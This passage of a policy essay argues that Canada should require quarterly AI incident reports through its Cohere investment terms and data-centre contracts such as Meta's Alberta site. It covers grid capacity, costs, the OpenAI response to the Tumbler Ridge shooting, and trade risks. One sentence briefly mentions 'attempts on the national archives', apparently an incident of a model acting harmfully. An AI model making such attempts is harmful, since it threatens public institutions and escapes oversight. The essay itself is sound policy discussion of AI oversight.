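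Ottawa should begin with money it has not yet paid out. In October it promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, in stages and with regular progress reports. In return, Cohere agreed to create jobs, keep its headquarters in Canada and continue working with the safety institute (Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026)). The government could ask for incident reports as part of that cooperation. In June it was also negotiating partnerships for data centres with a proposed 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030, and it could add a clause requiring incident reports to any contract it has not yet signed.

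Meta comes later because contractors broke ground in July, so Canada has lost its best chance to set terms for the first phase. But the site could grow from about 1 gigawatt to 1.8, and Meta has not said when (The Logic). The company would probably need further approvals to expand.

Those approvals depend mostly on Alberta. The province's grid operator set an interim limit of 1,200 megawatts for new large users, and Meta received 970 of them. At the end of July, data centres seeking a connection had asked for about 19,565 megawatts. Some of those projects will never be built, and Alberta now expects large data centres to bring their own power, so the shortage is smaller than those requests imply. But local authorities do turn projects down, as Rocky View County did with a 1,100-acre data centre campus in September 2025.

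The clause would cost Meta very little. If Meta spent C$2 million a year on reports, an invented and fairly generous figure, that would be about 1% of the C$197 million that Alberta estimates it will pay each year in transmission fees. Moving the site to Texas might save less than that, because California already requires similar reports and Canada could accept copies of them. If Norway and Finland, which also have cold climates and signed the Paris Call, adopted the same clause, a developer would have less reason to play the three countries off against one another.

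Canada has already won a concession from a developer by asking. In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, news emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT but had not told the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the company's executives and demanded concrete changes (Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026)). By April, he said Canada's institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" (meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). This meets several of the conditions for influence, though public anger might have forced OpenAI to act without a minister's intervention.

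Critics thought the meetings were a poor substitute for regulation. Jennifer Raso, a law professor at McGill University, told Global News that ministers should see themselves as responsible for regulating ChatGPT and similar tools. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, compared AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering instead of deciding for themselves what is serious enough to report. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, however, warned that requiring companies to report users' conversations to the police would raise fundamental privacy questions.

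The data centre clause largely avoids that problem because it concerns what a model did rather than what a customer wrote. But it would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, and it would have required a report about the attempts on the national archives only if OpenAI had taken space in one of the data centres concerned. These gaps are the strongest argument against the plan. A general law would reach every developer that serves Canadians, including those with no building in the country. Canada should want such a law eventually, and could use the clause to work out what a good report contains while parliament debates the law.

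Timing matters more for Canada than for Korea. Announcing the clause this month could disturb the trade talks just before the Miami summit, so Ottawa should wait until January. Meanwhile, its negotiators should watch the wording of the deal. Carney said Washington added late demands in August that would have limited Canada's ability to make trade deals with other countries. A broad promise on digital rules, like the one Korea accepted, could block the plan before it starts. If Canada has to accept one, it should insist on an exception for safety reports.

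After that, the best protection against Section 338 is to apply the clause to Cohere first, with the same wording. Washington could still retaliate, since it can raise tariffs without a good argument. If it threatened a tariff over the clause, Canada could drop the requirement for Meta and keep it for projects that receive federal money, because a reporting requirement is not worth risking the Canadian car industry.

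In twelve months, anyone should be able to read the clause in a published contract and see a quarterly incident count. The companies should file even when the count is zero, because otherwise nobody could tell a quarter without incidents from a missing report. A count from Cohere alone would show that the system works, but influence over a frontier developer requires Meta or a similar company to sign.

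Alberta is the most likely obstacle. Its government wants the investment, the jobs and the C$250 million a year it expects the province to receive from Meta's project, and may see little benefit in having incident reports sent to Ottawa. Alberta's rules for large data centres already cover power, water and infrastructure costs, according to The Tech Capital, so the province could easily add a line on incidents. Ottawa could offer to send Alberta every report that concerns the province's power grid or hospitals. If the next large project is approved without the clause, the federal government should stop waiting for Meta and focus on a national law.
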